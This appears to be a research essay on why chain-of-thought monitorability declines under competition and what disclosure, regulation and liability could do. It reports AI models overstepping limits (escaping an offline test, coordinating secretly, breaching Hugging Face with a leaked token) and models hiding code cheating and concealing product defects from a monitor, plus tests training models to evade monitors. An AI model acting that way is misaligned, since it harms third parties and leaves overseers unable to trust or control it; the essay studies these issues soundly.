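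Outside monitors often can't read a model's reasoning even when its developer can. Pachocki explains that OpenAI has hidden raw chains of thought from users since its first reasoning model, mainly so that nobody would have a reason to train the text to look acceptable, and secondarily to stop competitors from training their own models on it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning for two of them. Apollo never had that access to Sol, so it had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5. When AISI used the reasoning summaries that OpenAI gives to customers, up to 80% of them were missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

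### Which losses does competition explain?

Competition best explains the choice of a looped architecture. A developer can build a model without loops, but if looping gives the same performance for less money, the more readable design carries a legibility tax. Lisp's designers faced the same kind of choice with fexprs. But the evidence that looping caused much of Astra's decline is limited. Looping's most likely contribution is to the jump in what Astra can do without text, and OpenAI changed too many things between Sol and Astra for outsiders to isolate that effect.

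Better pretraining is different because developers lower perplexity to make models more capable, and the reduced need for text is a side effect. A company with no competitors would see the same effect if it built a better model. Competition affects how quickly this happens and discourages one remedy, using a smaller model that reasons at greater length. A company that accepted this monitorability tax would have to charge more or accept lower profits while its competitors sold the larger model.

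The most direct source of training pressure on the text is grading the chain of thought itself, which could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out. OpenAI tries to avoid this but has done it by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judges that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused about releasing the affected models. For Astra, OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading. Competition doesn't explain such accidents well, although hurried developers may make more of them. In this case it even helped a little, because wanting to stop competitors from copying the text gave OpenAI another reason to hide it from users, and therefore to leave it ungraded.

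Indirect pressure comes more from the market. Customers want agents that send messages and use tools, and developers have to grade that behaviour. Customers also pay for reasoning tokens and wait while the model writes them, which gives developers a reason to prefer short chains of thought. OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained Astra to be brief, but brevity accounts for most of Astra's lower scores in the standard tests. In December 2025, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability at the scale then in use, so the timing of Astra's results suggests that the effects of this training can change quickly.

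Of the three causes, training pressure may be the easiest to counteract without giving up capability. The reward that Anwar and colleagues designed for informative reasoning helped three models whose chains of thought had deteriorated in different ways. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not deteriorated. But such a reward can only encourage a model to write more informatively. If the model can do a task in a single pass, it still doesn't need the text, so there is less reason to trust the text for monitoring.

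## What could keep legible designs in use?

A developer that rewards informative reasoning, or turns down a more efficient but less readable architecture, risks falling behind rivals that don't. How much it can give up before that happens depends partly on how close those rivals are.

### A simple race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team therefore doesn't mind who succeeds when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster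 when e is 1. A readable design counts as safety here if it makes disasters less likely but reduces capability somewhat.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can win only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Its two options are worth

```
cut safety and win:     s − Δ
let the leader win:     s × (1 − e)
```

The second team holds back if letting the leader win is worth at least as much to it as winning, which is true when s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. The second team could win by dropping its safety to 0.2, but that win would be worth 0.2, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by competing. Doubling the lead raises the leader's safety to 0.8.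 If the top two teams are tied, they take no precautions.

Information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1, each with a capability that is a random number between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows every capability. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%.

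Real competition is less harsh than the model's race for a single prize, because AI companies release new systems every few months and a company that falls behind can catch up. However, the model assumes that a disaster hurts the winner as much as anyone, and a real developer may bear only a small part of the harm it causes.

### Turning a tax into a delay

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put these gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If a readable design needs T times as much computing as an opaque one, its developer can wait until better algorithms have made up the difference:

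```
delay in years = ln T / ln 6
```

For a twofold tax, this is 0.69 / 1.79 = 0.39 years, or about 4.6 months. Here are the delays for some of the taxes in earlier sections:

| Readable design | Tax | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling's concept module | at least 1.04 | at least 8 days |
| Standard transformer instead of a full-bandwidth one | 1.35 | 2 months |
| Weight-sparse transformer, low estimate | 100 | 2.6 years |
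| Weight-sparse transformer, high estimate | 1,000 | 3.9 years |

Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, they improve by a factor of 1.57 in three months and 1.82 in four. A closed developer whose legible design needed twice as much compute would therefore lose its whole lead over open-weight models and a little more. If the design needed 1.35 times as much, the developer would keep a month or two of its lead.

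But the closed developers' nearest rivals are usually each other, and they may be much less than three months behind. A two-week lead covers a tax of only 1.07.

This calculation's most important assumption is that training and running costs can be treated alike. Extra training costs can delay a model's release, while extra running costs needn't delay it but make every answer more expensive for as long as customers use the model. Agents that communicated in text took about four times as long as agents that shared activations, which the formula converts into a nine-month delay. Yet a company could release the text version on the same day as the opaque one and charge more for it. The increase in a company's total computing bill also depends on how it divides its spending. If 20% goes on training and 80% on serving customers, doubling the cost of training raises the bill by 20%, while doubling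 the cost of serving raises it by 80%.

The formula also assumes that new algorithms help readable designs as much as opaque ones, and that the developer can't buy more chips. The sixfold rate is also uncertain. At threefold a year, a twofold tax would set a developer back 7.6 months. I wouldn't put much weight on any single figure in the table, but the difference between the top two rows and the bottom two is too large to be due to these assumptions. Competing developers might accept a tax of a few percent, or even a third, but they are very unlikely to accept a hundredfold tax on a general-purpose model.

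### Making readable reasoning cheaper

One way to keep legible designs in use is to reduce the extra computation they need. Anwar and colleagues designed a reward for informative chains of thought that reduces this overhead when a developer has trained a model to be brief. On science questions, the reward restored over half of the lost clarity and kept about 80% of the token savings. If the original model wrote 1,000 tokens and the brief model wrote 500, the repaired model would write about 600, or 1.2 times as many as the brief model.

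The reward targets the least informative chains. An average can rise because clear chains get clearer, which does little to help a monitor understand the obscure ones. Anwar and colleagues therefore gave the most informative quarter of chains for each question the same reward, so that improving them further earned nothing more.

Anwar and colleagues' second case was a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. Training reduced the cheating from 86.3% of attempts to 26.6% and made the remaining cheating easier to catch. Honest, working solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. They distinguish "revelation", in which a model does the same thing but describes it openly, from "replacement", in which it starts doing something else. Most of the improvement in working solutions was replacement. The original model could already write correct code after the right kind of reasoning,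 and the training made it produce that reasoning more often.

In the third case, the model answered customers' questions about products. It had learned from made-up documents to conceal defects, and from other documents that a monitor would read its reasoning and might have it shut down. The model denied 55.6% of defects, and a monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After the new training, it denied 24.5% of defects, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. The improvement was large but incomplete, since the model had denied only 0.7% of defects before it read any of the documents.

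The method has limits. When a smaller model judged ethical dilemmas, the training nearly doubled the length of its reasoning, from 33 sentences to 61. The share of chains of thought with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose only from 15% to 18%, well within the margin of error. Anwar and colleagues haven't yet shown that the gains survive further training or a determined attempt at evasion, and they expect the method to need a lot of compute for agents that work through many steps. An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proves that carrying information about the output is necessary but not sufficient for a chain of thought to be monitorable. The monitor must also be able to extract that information and use it correctly.

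Some fixes might not reduce performance. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* examines models whose developers grade only the final output. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may also start to produce safe-looking reasoning. Such reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces it. The paper's two remedies improved both monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training. If the largest models respond the same way, even developers who don't care about monitoring would have a reason to adopt these remedies.

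### What monitoring is worth to a developer

Readable reasoning can also save more money than it costs by preventing expensive accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during internal tests of the models' hacking ability. OpenAI had meant them to work separately and offline, but they left each other messages on a server for software packages and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. One of them wrote in its chain of thought, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope".

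OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not been running its monitors on these tests, and it noticed the suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the models first extracted passwords and keys from Hugging Face's servers.

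This estimate probably overstates how well the monitor works. While reviewing old training runs, OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for the same kinds of behaviour. If the current monitor includes those improvements, it has an advantage that it won't have in the next incident.

An alert is also useless if nobody acts on it. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to the hacking tests and found the message board. The on-call staff advised that the tests didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

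cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from a European think tank, raises another problem. The models often didn't hide what they were doing, but their incriminating thoughts were scattered among millions of runs, and a monitor that flags too many of these is no use. The first leads that OpenAI's staff could act on came from its computer systems, not from the models' reasoning. OpenAI also found that a separate reviewer, which checks a model's proposed actions before they take effect, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. So it isn't clear how much the reasoning text would have added to good monitoring of actions.

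After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. We can compare this kind of delay with the delay from a legibility tax. Suppose an accident sets a developer back three months, and readable reasoning cuts the chance of one this year from 30% to 10%. Readable reasoning then saves an expected 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 months, enough to justify a tax of about 1.09. This calculation omits lost customers and legal costs, which would justify a higher tax. It also omits the harm to Hugging Face, which a developer has less reason to count.

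OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This safeguard gets worse if the models' reasoning becomes less informative, so OpenAI has some reason of its own to keep that reasoning readable.

### When disclosure is enough

A developer may be willing to pay for a readable design only if its rivals do the same. Suppose two developers each choose a readable or an opaque design. The table gives one developer's payoff, in made-up units:

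| | Rival is readable | Rival is opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Stay readable | 10 | 6 |
| Go opaque, no penalty | 11 | 9 |
| Go opaque, penalty of 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Go opaque, penalty of 4 | 7 | 5 |

With no penalty for opacity, a developer does better by going opaque whatever its rival does, even though both would do better if both stayed readable (10 each instead of 9). Learning the rival's choice doesn't help. With a penalty of 2, perhaps from bad publicity or nervous customers, the best choice is to match the rival. Disclosure can then be enough to keep both readable, because a developer that sees its rival staying readable has no reason to switch. With a penalty of 4, staying readable is better whatever the rival does, so developers don't need to know what their rivals chose.

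*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* relies on the middle case and argues that developers may hesitate to make sacrifices for monitorability unless they are assured that competitors will too. It also predicts that disclosure will damage the reputation of any developer whose models become less monitorable. But OpenAI published its poor results for GPT-6 Astra, attracted a lot of criticism and released the model anyway. The paper concludes that reputation alone may not be enough.

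### What developers could report

The industry had already agreed on some principles. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, asks developers to publish monitorability tests and use the results when they choose algorithms, data and architectures. It also says that, "all else equal", developers should avoid training chains of thought to look nice, and should prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of dependent steps.

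The qualification "all else equal" excludes the choices developers face, since they consider a less readable architecture because it performs better or costs less. The Forum does give one example of a real sacrifice, in which a developer rejects a slight gain in capability because it would make the reasoning much harder to read. It doesn't specify how large a gain would justify the loss of readability, and it notes that other considerations may override its advice.

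Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, is more specific. Under it, companies would report the opaque serial depth of their models, the longest computation a model can do without passing through readable text. A company could give this figure as a multiple of a public model's depth, which would make it meaningful without revealing the design. The report would cover every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood points out that a company can abandon an architecture more cheaply early on than after building products on it.

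Depth measures only what a design makes possible, so Redwood also wants companies to test what their models do. In one test, a model tries to complete a forbidden side task while a monitor reads its reasoning. Testers first simply tell the model not to get caught, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. Roughly every six months, outside experts would see the full results, run their own tests and publish their findings. Each company would also publish a policy on how it weighs performance against monitorability.

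The audit in *Transparency Disclosures* suggests that much of this is feasible. The first version, for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), asked developers to report four indicators and to give outsiders access to chains of thought. The November update counts this access as a fifth indicator and extends it to relevant architectural details. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each omit some of the five, but together they have reported all of them. Because they define and measure the indicators differently, readers can't yet compare the companies directly. For example, Google DeepMind calls its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, but readers can't tell from this whether Argon is easier or harder to monitor than Astra.

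In the race model, teams take more risks when they learn each other's capabilities, which is a reason for companies to be careful about what they disclose. If a company reports that its new model is twice as deep and much more capable, other developers might copy the design. Information about safety is more likely to reassure them, but a report on architecture can contain information about both capabilities and safety.

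### Regulation and liability

Governments could raise the penalty for opaque designs or require developers to reassure rivals that their own designs remain legible. According to The Next Web, under the European Union's code of practice, developers evaluate monitorability and report it in a filing to the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. A confidential filing helps the regulator, but rivals can't use it to see what a company is doing unless the regulator or the company publishes it.

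The United States has chosen a voluntary approach. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that six companies agreed in September 2026 to independent audits and stronger internal controls. They plan to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). These auditors could check reports on architecture and monitorability if their contracts gave them enough access.

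Liability could keep legible designs in use by making developers pay for more of the harm their models cause. Suppose an opaque design saves a company $50 million a year but raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 10%. The extra expected harm is $80 million a year. The opaque design is still cheaper for the company if it has to pay for only a tenth of that harm, or $8 million, but the legible design is cheaper if it has to pay for all of it.

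An opaque model can also make a legal claim harder to prove, because victims may be unable to show why the model acted as it did. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability for such harms. US courts can already let a jury infer that evidence a party deliberately destroyed was unfavorable to that party. A legislature could create a similar presumption against developers that choose designs that leave no readable record. This would encourage developers to keep records, but it would be hard to apply to a model that writes out plenty of reasoning and omits the part that matters.

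Liability is also a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. The race in Armstrong and colleagues' model risks disasters of that size.

### Can anyone check?

All these measures depend on whether outsiders can verify what a company reports. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that covered only released models would have missed it. Outsiders may not know that such models exist.

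Redwood suggests that outside evaluators could verify a report on depth without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. This protects trade secrets, but it works only if employees understand the whole design and are willing to speak up. Direct access to the architecture would provide better evidence, but companies have some reason to resist it. Anthropic has warned that sharing architectural details carries a high risk of accidental leaks. Access to reasoning text may be easier to arrange, since several developers have already shared raw chains of thought from internal models with the evaluator METR under agreed terms.

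### Protecting text that no longer helps

Even if verification works, a rule might keep models writing out their reasoning after the text has stopped being useful. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, partly because of better pretraining. A limit on opaque serial depth wouldn't prevent this. A developer could comply with a rule requiring written reasoning by having its model write pages of text it doesn't need, and customers would pay for the extra tokens.

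One safeguard is to measure how much legible reasoning helps a monitor. *Transparency Disclosures* calls this "uplift", the difference in performance between a monitor that can read the reasoning and one that sees only actions. If a monitor catches 70% of bad behaviour from actions alone and 90% with the reasoning, the uplift is 20 percentage points. If the figures for a later model are 80% and 81%, the developer gains very little by keeping the reasoning legible. Uplift can shrink because the reasoning has become less informative or because monitoring actions has improved, and a regulator would want to respond differently to each. A small average uplift could also hide a rare kind of planning that shows up only in the reasoning.

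Better readouts of activations could make written reasoning unnecessary. The Frontier Model Forum's preference for architectures that reason in text applies only until interpretability methods offer similar insight. They don't yet, because natural language autoencoders still produce many false claims and the J-lens covers only a small part of a model's state. But these methods could take little compute if a company applied them to only a small sample of its models' answers. If such readouts became reliable, a rule that required written reasoning would make developers give up more efficiency for no extra safety. A rule that required a certain rate of detection would let them switch to readouts, though regulators would then need tests that a deceptive model couldn't pass by behaving well only during testing.

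For now, the two approaches may help each other. Anwar and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations, to predict whether the model would answer harmful requests safely. On one set of requests, the probe's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 71.4% to 80.2% after the model was trained for informative reasoning.
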